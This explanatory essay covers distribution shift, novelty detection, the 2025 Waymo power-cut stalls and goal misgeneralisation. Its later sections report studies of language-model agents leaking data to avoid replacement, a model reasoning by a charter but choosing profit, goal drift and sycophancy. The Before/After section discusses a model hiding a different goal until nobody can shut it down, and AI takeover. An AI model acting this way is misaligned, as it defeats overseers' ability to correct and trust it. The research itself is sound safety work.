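For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole new domain and −0.60 in the selected subset. A correlation can be negative on most of the examples and still be positive overall, because a large difference in accuracy on a small group can outweigh a small difference on a large one. Suppose model B scores higher than model A in the original domain. On three quarters of the new examples, A gets 70% and B gets 68%. On the remaining quarter, A gets 60% and B gets 80%. Overall, B's accuracy is 71% and A's is 67.5%.

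Any method that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the controls matter. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just collecting hard cases. Picking the examples most unlike the training images didn't reproduce the effect either, which suggests that looking for unusual examples may not find the dangerous ones. When the researchers searched with some families of network and tested on others, the correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion was the same for the chest X-rays.

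In Terra Incognita, a set of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, the selected examples include partly hidden bobcats in infrared images, while the excluded ones include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. In the chest X-rays, a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the selected subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). For the tissue slides, nobody has a good description of what the selected examples share.

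Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, but hospitals may also differ in what they record as an abnormality. If so, the models that best learned the labelling habits of the first hospitals would do worst where the habits differ. That would be a change in the relation between input and label, which would need a different remedy. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy could be lost. In the example with A and B, the reversal on three quarters of the cases means a loss of only 2 percentage points. In their published abstract, they write with suitable caution that the positive line "can be an artifact" of mixing different kinds of examples.

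The reversal disappeared for models trained on images paired with text and not trained further on these tasks. On the selected subsets, the correlation for these models ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. This is weak evidence that broad training makes models robust because, as with CLIP, it is unclear which images are familiar to such a model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that large models may do well on them partly because the benchmarks overlap with their training data.

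### What this means for choosing a model

Most shifts in these benchmarks are mild and largely preserve the relations that good models rely on, causal or not. For similar shifts, the evidence favours using all the available features, tuning ordinary training carefully, and picking the model with the best score on held-out data. A hospital that buys a model from a similar hospital with similar treatment habits could reasonably follow this approach. It should still expect some loss of accuracy and check the results for separate groups of patients, since the model with the best average score can be the worst choice for a particular group.

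The same evidence is a poor guide to reversals because the benchmarks contain so few of them. Even if the 16 tasks of Nastl and Hardt were a random sample of the shifts a system will meet, causal predictors winning none of them would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with their winning in up to 17% of cases. In the earlier example with X₁ and X₂, the causal rule became the better choice when the chance of a noisier X₂ reached only one in nine, or about 11%. The tasks are also not a random sample, since they come from existing surveys and medical records.

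The most useful new data would come from times when something outside the researchers' control changed the familiar relations between variables. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for such natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Hospital records from spring 2020, when sepsis alerts surged, would be one place to start, though they cover only reversals that have already happened.

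## Whether a system can tell that it has left familiar conditions

A model that would fail in a new environment does less damage if a person or the system detects the change first and the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down or asking a person. Engineers then need only a guarantee for the environment family and a fallback that is tolerable outside it. By the two-worlds argument, a car that must choose between going and waiting on every snowy image can't avoid some minimum error, but slowing down and calling for help may be acceptable in both worlds.

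How much this helps depends on the detector. Let q be the share of out-of-family situations, a the detector's false-alarm rate on familiar ones, and m the share of out-of-family situations it misses. If the fallback costs c, the model's average loss is r inside the family and at most L outside it, the expected loss is at most

$$(1-q)(r+a\,c)+q\,\big[(1-m)\,c+m\,L\big]$$

With q = 2%, r = 1%, L = 1, c = 0.1, a = 1% and m = 10%, this comes to about 1.5%, compared with 3% for a car without a detector. The hardest number to estimate is m, because it concerns situations that nobody has listed. A late alarm also counts as a miss, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second.

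### Scores for single inputs

Most detectors give each input a novelty score and flag inputs whose score passes a threshold. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. If it flags 95% of novel images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in a thousand is novel, only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

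The simplest score uses the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each label a probability, and an input counts as novel if the highest of these is low. But a model can be very confident about inputs far from any training example. With a single feature x, for instance, it might learn

$$P(\text{wait}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

from examples clustered around x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 1 it gives "wait" a probability of 88%. At x = 10, where it has had no examples at all, the probability is above 99.9999%, because confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the labels. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, attributes overconfidence on novel data to ordinary training, which does not produce a conservative boundary.

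Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using confidence scores to detect unfamiliar inputs confuses two kinds of uncertainty. A low score means that the model is unsure which known label fits, whereas the engineer wants to know whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

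Systems commonly mistake novel inputs for familiar ones and familiar inputs for novel ones. In tests of 14 image models, Li and colleagues set thresholds on the confidence scores to accept 95% of familiar photographs. On average, more than 60% of the novel photographs also passed. Familiar photographs that show several objects often get uncertain labels, and the AUROC for telling these apart from novel photographs was only about 0.6.

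The same happened with text. A model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right on 96% of familiar pairs, but a check based on its confidence scores accepted as familiar more than 92% of the pairs from each of two other collections. One of these collections is for the same task, so accepting its pairs may be harmless.

### Distances, densities and ensembles

Another family of detectors uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before it chooses a label. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

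$$d(x)=\min_c\ (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here e(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ records how the features usually vary. A deviation counts more in a direction where familiar examples vary little.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features works only if those features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Even when the features do contain a difference, irrelevant features can obscure it. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped detect one kind of novelty made detection of others worse.

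Detecting unfamiliar conditions also conflicts with robustness. Engineers who want a driving policy to work in any weather train it to ignore the weather, and the better they succeed, the less information its features contain about snow.

Density models don't use labels. They estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and improbable inputs count as novel. But a better density model is not always a better detector. Li and colleagues give an example where familiar data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel data follow the same curve with mean 2. The correct density model assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left assigns lower density to larger numbers, and its AUROC is 0.92. An engineer has to know which side the novel data will lie on to choose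 the better detector.

Another novelty score is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks like the one that Grau-Moya and colleagues used. But networks trained on enough familiar examples may agree about nearly everything, including inputs unlike any of those examples. Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the familiar data increased when they used a related method, which keeps a probability distribution over a model's parameters.

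Engineers can also train a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. A related technique, which trains a model to be uncertain about a large collection of outliers, cut accuracy on mildly shifted images by more than 10%.

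Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Even with features from a very large network trained on web images, a classifier couldn't fully separate familiar photographs from similar novel ones, and its AUROC stayed below 0.95. That classifier had been given examples of both kinds, which no real detector gets in advance. Li and colleagues argue convincingly against relying on these scores to detect novelty that closely resembles the familiar, such as an unknown species of mushroom. Their results are weaker evidence against using the scores to detect more obvious changes, such as a camera suddenly producing static.

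### Testing a batch of inputs

Some changes can't be detected from any single input. If 10% of the training images show rain, one rainy image doesn't reveal that half of the day's images show rain. A two-sample test can detect such a change by comparing a batch of recent inputs with a batch from training. Engineers choose a measure of difference, such as the gap between the two batches' shares of rainy images, and calculate it. They then pool the images, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the original. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the splits, they conclude that the source has changed.

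The test can be very sensitive if the batch is large. The share of rainy images in a random batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 12% would go unnoticed. In a batch of 900 the standard deviation is 1 point, so the same rise is two standard deviations. But the images have to be roughly independent, and 900 consecutive frames of one wet street are closer to a single observation. Collecting a proper batch takes time, so the method is better suited to a company monitoring its fleet than to a car approaching a junction. The test also can't show whether a change in the share of rain is harmful.

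### When detection is learnable

Better methods might seem likely to remove these errors eventually. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in several settings no method can. Their learner gets n examples from known classes. In deployment, an unknown share of the inputs comes from other classes, and the learner has to label the familiar inputs correctly and flag the rest. Detection is learnable if some algorithm A satisfies

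$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R_D(h)\Big]\le\varepsilon(n)\qquad\text{for every } D\in\mathcal{D}$$

Here S is the training sample, D is one combination of familiar and novel data, 𝒟 is the set of combinations that might occur, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. With enough familiar data, the algorithm has to perform almost as well as the best detector in H for every combination in 𝒟.

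When novel inputs overlap with familiar ones, a system may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose 1% of the recordings show fog. In one possible deployment, all the hazy images show fog. In another, most of them show wildfire smoke, which looks the same on camera but which the company would want its cars to flag. As in the two-worlds argument, the company can't tell from the recordings which case holds, so no detector can do as well as possible in both.

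Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel data don't overlap. In an extended version of their earlier work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that for a standard type of neural network and data without overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. When it is finite, a large enough sample will include nearly everything familiar, so an input not in the sample is probably novel. When it is infinite, an unseen input may be novel or may be another example of something familiar. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are 2 to the power 10,000 black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, so this is little practical help.

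Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. When they relax the requirement that one sample size be enough for every case, several of the negative results become positive. An engineer may therefore be able to learn a detector for her problem with enough data, but not know how much she needs.

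### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. The model returns a set of labels instead of one, and the method guarantees how often the set includes the right label. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For each one they calculate how badly the right label fits, for instance as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. They sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a cut-off. For a new input X, the set C(X) contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off, and

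$$\Pr\big[Y\in C(X)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If the new example is exchangeable with the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Guo's calibrated radius relies on the same argument. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces larger sets. If a set contains both "go" and "wait", that is a reason for the car to use its fallback.

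The 90% is an average over familiar conditions. It might combine 95% coverage on dry roads, which make up nine tenths of the images, with 45% in the rain. If it rains half the time in a new city, coverage falls to 70%, even if coverage in each kind of weather stays the same. The new images are then not exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Engineers can set an alarm for unfamiliar inputs by ranking the novelty scores of familiar ones. If the alarm goes off only when a score exceeds the 95th lowest of 99 familiar scores, a new input from familiar conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering it. This limits false alarms but not misses, because an unfamiliar input, such as a snowy image, will pass if its score is ordinary.

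### When the inputs look normal

All the detectors so far examine inputs, so they can't detect a change that affects only the relation between input and outcome. If the images in a new city have the same distribution as those in the old one, any alarm based on images goes off equally often in both, even if the correct answers have changed.

| Change | A single image | A batch of images | Outcomes |
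|---|---|---|---|
| Snow appears for the first time | may look strange | looks strange if snow is common | errors may rise |
| Rain becomes five times as common | looks familiar | looks strange | errors may rise |
| Turning right at a red light becomes illegal | looks familiar | looks familiar | errors rise |

Catching the last kind of change requires comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, and its owner checks cases in batches of 400, raising an alarm when a batch contains nine or more errors. About 2% of batches would trigger a false alarm before the change, and about 85% would trigger an alarm after it.

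However, outcomes often arrive late. A lender may wait years to find out which borrowers default. Sometimes the outcome can't show whether the prediction was right, because acting on the prediction changed what happened. If a hospital treats a patient after a sepsis alert and she stays well, the alert may have been correct or unnecessary. A car that turns right at a red light in New York may get no sign that this is a mistake unless it compares its behaviour with other drivers'.

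### SAIL-ON: novelty that the designers could not see

The most systematic attempt to test whether agents can notice and handle novelty was SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods and lessons. To keep the novelties unexpected, SAIL-ON put a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six that evaluated them. It also required each agent to work in several domains, including *Monopoly*, *Minecraft*, *Angry Birds* and image recognition.

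The programme sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with changes to chess.

| Type of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns. |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy. |
| Actions | The opponent takes more time over each move. |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions. |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player one of their own. |
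| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns. |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type. |
| Events | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay. |

By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a further one of military interest.

Each trial began with ordinary games, and the evaluators then introduced a novelty at a point unknown to the agent. They measured detection in three ways: the share of trials in which the agent raised its first alarm after the change, the number of games it needed to do so, and the share of trials with a false alarm. An agent that raises a correct alarm in 70 trials out of 100, a premature one in 10 and none in 20 scores 0.7 for correct detection and 0.1 for false alarms. The delay is measured only over the 70 correct trials, so an agent that detects only obvious changes may seem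 to detect novelty quickly.

Two ratios measured recovery by comparing the agent with a strong baseline that had no means of adapting to novelty:

$$\mathrm{NRP}=\frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{PTI}=\frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}}+P_{\text{baseline, after}}}$$

P is performance, such as the share of games won. If the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, NRP is 0.75 and PTI is 0.67. The agent's win rate is three quarters of the baseline's original rate and twice its new one. PTI alone can mislead, because an agent that wins 2% of games when the baseline wins 1% also gets 0.67. The evaluators calculated both ratios over all games after the change and over the first tenth of them, and PTI over the last tenth too, to separate quick reactions from eventual recovery.

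Holder and colleagues report that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Identifying the type of novelty did not significantly improve adaptation either. Some agents had no means of adapting but coped anyway, because their approach didn't rely on the details that had changed. For example, a chess program that searches ahead from the current position could still play if rooks and bishops swapped places at the start. An agent therefore has to divide its resources between noticing changes and coping with them.

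Agents in games could explore and learn from the results of their moves, while image recognisers had to request labels. The firewall was essential, but the secrecy it required made it hard for other scientists to verify the results. The programme's researchers also found no clear way to measure a novelty's difficulty in advance, so a good score on one set of novelties is limited evidence of how well a system will do on the next.

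These lessons suggest choosing robust policies over elaborate alarms, at least when an agent can lose a few games without serious harm while it adapts. A car on a public road usually can't make mistakes safely while it adapts, so the fallback is more important.

### Operating limits and fallbacks

Companies that run driverless cars state an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may drive, such as particular areas, types of road and kinds of weather. This domain is a legal version of an environment family, and California's motor vehicle department publishes a description of it for each company with a permit. The limits help only if somebody notices when a car is about to cross them and the car can then respond safely.

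A fallback also has operating limits. Stopping can cause an accident, and calling for help requires a working connection and a person free to answer. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each car independently needed an agent 1% of the time, about 30 would need one at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 70 agents would practically always be enough. But if a single event meant that 800 cars needed a one-minute check at once, the last car would wait more than ten minutes, and might need another check at the next junction.

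Outsiders can't repeat this calculation with real data. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes they first send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

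Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that the car continued by itself after over 96% of all the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car.

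The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the ones that stopped had generally recognised that something was unusual and followed their instructions, so novelty detection was not the problem. A dark signal was a familiar condition for each car. However, the shared queue for help depended on requests being scattered, and during the power cut they were not.

The same event also weakened the protections behind the queue. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, which carry requests for help. Waymo's facilities lost power too. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote agents handle each car separately.

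Emergency services, the last resort for moving a stranded car, received about 40% more calls than on an average day, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), although most were unrelated to driverless cars. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it undercounted.

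The power cut was not a black swan for the city. SFMTA argues that widespread outages and earthquakes are certain to happen. It describes an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response. It wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and exercises to test them. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings called for backup remote operations.

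Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert is in effect a batch test on the whole fleet, so it can reveal a city-wide event that no single car could recognise. But it may miss a surge in requests with another cause. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 holiday gridlock drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked traffic for hours. Here again, waiting was the cautious response for each car but failed when many cars had to wait for a long time.

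Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations there. This shortens the queue of requests, but it removes a human check at junctions where the company had thought one worthwhile. The effect on safety depends on how often those checks had prevented a mistake, and Waymo's accounts of the power cut do not include that figure.

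## Whether an agent's goals carry over with its abilities

The Waymo cars in San Francisco caused harm by standing still, and the harm ended once somebody moved them. A system can also keep its skills in unfamiliar conditions but use them to pursue a goal its designers never wanted, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated landscape. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost some for each wrong one. The order varied, but in training a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and lost little reward. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed skilfully, kept incurring penalties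 and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its reward falling throughout.

An error rate would count both cases as failures, though only the second agent kept making things worse. Langosco, Koch and colleagues argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

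Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if it does some task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that task. They count a failure as one of goals rather than ability only if the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training.

Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two failures apart. They calculate how probable an agent's path τ would be if it were heading for some goal R:

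$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here η(R) is the probability given to each goal beforehand. They compare the path's probability under this formula with its probability under simple rules that react only to the square ahead. They tested the method on a small grid, using paths they had constructed. It gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent had produced the paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location, and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation is impractical in large environments.

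### Coins, mazes and monsters

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, the platform game with generated levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and monsters, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

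"Move right" describes this behaviour better than "go to the wall where the coin used to be". When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, even though an agent that always ran to the end and ignored coins elsewhere would still have collected at least 98% of the available reward. More variation reduced the failure further.

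Variation was less effective in a maze game, where the agent had learned to go to the top right corner instead of the cheese. The researchers trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on the corner's location until the region was quite large.

Sometimes the agent's own success creates the new conditions. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it, and it can use shields to destroy the monsters. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting useless shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on the long games. Training on games of 100 steps, which include periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

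Engineers can also search for training levels that expose a substitute goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels by regret helps, since an agent pursuing a substitute goal has high regret wherever that goal and the true goal require different behaviour. But the search can find such levels only if the designer's family of levels contains them.

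These agents were small networks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail. The experiments therefore show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

### Two goals that fit the same training

The formal reason for the failure resembles the two-worlds argument, with goals in place of worlds. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call training conditions S ambiguous between two utility functions U and Ũ if both recommend the same behaviour throughout:

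$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[\tilde U]\qquad\text{for every }\sigma\in S$$

Goal-environment ambiguity means that the same policies π maximise expected utility under both U and Ũ in every training condition σ. If optimal behaviour under U and Ũ differs greatly somewhere outside S, a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training may produce one that pursues Ũ there.

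In the earlier example of the icy bridge, waiting is worth 0 and crossing is worth 1 − 10x on average, where x is the chance of ice, so the car should cross when x is below 10%. Suppose a second car has learned to value an icy crossing at −4 instead of −9. It values crossing at 1 − 5x on average, so it crosses when x is below 20%. If the chance of ice was below 10% or above 20% on every training night, the two cars behaved identically in training. On a night with a 15% chance of ice, the first car waits and the second crosses, which has a true average value of −0.5.

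Both cars estimate the chance of ice perfectly, so Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents must have learned a causal model does not settle whether goals carry over. Friedl and colleagues, who include both Richens and Everitt, point out that the theorem takes the utility function as given. It assumes an agent that already does well by the right utility under a large set of shifts, but it is uncertain whether training produces such an agent.

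Correct feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether computer code works, and she labels every training example correctly. The model may learn to predict whether the code works, or whether the engineer would think it works. These predictions differ when the code has a bug too subtle for her to notice. The problem is worse if her training labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, because every model that does its training task optimally will predict her opinion.

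The theorem shows only that an agent may end up with the wrong goal. It covers methods that evaluate an agent purely by its behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that inspects the agent's internal computation. Actual training methods also favour some goals over others, and the outcome depends heavily on which goals they favour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a pattern in these preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some for one goal and some for two goals in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations and fitted a score s to every object, so that

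$$\Pr(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agent's preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although its training had not required this. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and swapping the two stages could change the result considerably.

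Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. An engineer therefore can't assume that a preference found in one set-up will hold in another. But Brown and Young found that a simple model of training could predict their agents' preferences from their training history.

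### Language models with two possible motives

Developers now face the same ambiguity in language models, which they usually train to behave well with examples of good conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The statements fit both a taste for affordable things and a taste for American ones. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second to endorse more pro-American political opinions.

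This extra stage of reading is called midtraining. Li and colleagues also tested it on a more serious problem, in which models working as a company's email agent discovered that they might be replaced and could prevent it by harmful means such as leaking data. Midtraining plus ordinary examples of good conversation cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. The conversations contained nothing like the email task, so this is evidence that developers can make intended goals carry over. In one of the models, a large amount of ordinary training with written-out reasoning also brought the rate close to zero, so the test can't show whether midtraining still helps at that scale.

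*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) then tested how firmly such goals hold, using models that chose ships for trading voyages. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, and tested them on voyages where the two conflicted.

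| Documents read first | Follows that motive after ambiguous examples | Follows it when 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The 2% was 164 examples, compared with 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents. As in CoinRun, a small share of examples had a large effect, presumably because the other 98% gave no information about which motive was intended. Developers can therefore correct a goal with only a few examples, but a few carelessly chosen ones can also spoil it.

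The altered charter model also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less often as doing so became more expensive. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as the unaltered model. When Baines and colleagues trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of the examples, it often reasoned in the charter's terms, sometimes quoting the charter word for word, and then picked the profitable ship.

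Describing a rule was also much less effective than demonstrating it. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. Midtraining raised compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, whereas the models learned the five demonstrated rules fully. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reported negative early results, using a different set of documents. The effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning and did not extend to realistic tests.

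An agent can also drift from its goal during a single long task. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of goal drift, found that all the agents tested drifted more over long tasks that required them to adapt, and under pressure from competing goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that more recent models did better under direct pressure, keeping to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits, but often abandoned it after reading a record in which a weaker agent had drifted. Even outside goal-directed tasks, a model's behaviour can worsen while its abilities remain. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) finds that models remained competent when inputs were rewritten in an altered form, but became more prone to flattery and stereotypes.

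### Before and After

The most pessimistic view of these failures comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, divides the future into Before, when no AI could kill everyone even if it preferred to, and After, when one could. Researchers can safely test an AI only Before, but its good behaviour has to continue After.

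They compare this with making a colleague, Bob, dictator of a country. We could first make him mock dictator of a town. His good conduct there would be weak evidence of how he would rule the country, because abusing a mock office while the townspeople watch and can still remove him is very different from ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

Researchers might test an AI by making it believe that it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only an AI weak enough to be fooled. An AI that is told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers might instead read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would depend on a theory of its mind that nobody had tested under those conditions. Having several AIs police one another doesn't avoid the problem,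 since this would also have to work the first time it mattered.

Shah and colleagues make the argument more precise by imagining two models that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intend. The other has a different goal but knows that the designers would shut it down for misbehaving. If the second model acts differently only when nobody can stop it, tests run while people still can stop it won't tell the two apart.

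Yudkowsky argued in his earlier essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. A toy experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how an agent can learn from a mistake too late. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became skilled, it destroyed nearly all of them, and it learned restraint only after a long period of almost no reward. When the researchers changed the environment so that an empty forest could not regrow, the agent cut down every tree, and nothing it learned afterwards could help.

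Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt in conditions they couldn't reproduce, as with some space probes. They think this takes strong predictive theories, which AI research lacks, and conclude that nobody should try to make AI as capable as possible.

It seems right that no safe test samples the decisive conditions, but this shows only that a dangerous goal could stay hidden. The prediction in the book's title, that everyone will die, also requires a reason to expect the wrong goal. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book uses an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans for genetic fitness, but we ended up wanting ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar comparison and suggest that training will often produce substitute goals because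 these are easier to learn or bring more frequent rewards.

### Replies to the pessimists

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several published critics of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the book's thesis unproven and thinks the risk depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a takeover would succeed, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

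One objection to the evolution analogy is that natural selection could not tell our ancestors to pursue fitness, or deliberately expose them to sweet foods that didn't improve it. Engineers can explain a goal to a system and arrange situations that separate the goal from what usually accompanies it, as the cheese and CoinRun experiments show. The analogy still has some force, because engineers can't train a system on options that don't exist yet, just as our ancestors never encountered sucralose. It illustrates how a goal can go wrong, but is little help in estimating how often that will happen when people are trying to prevent it.

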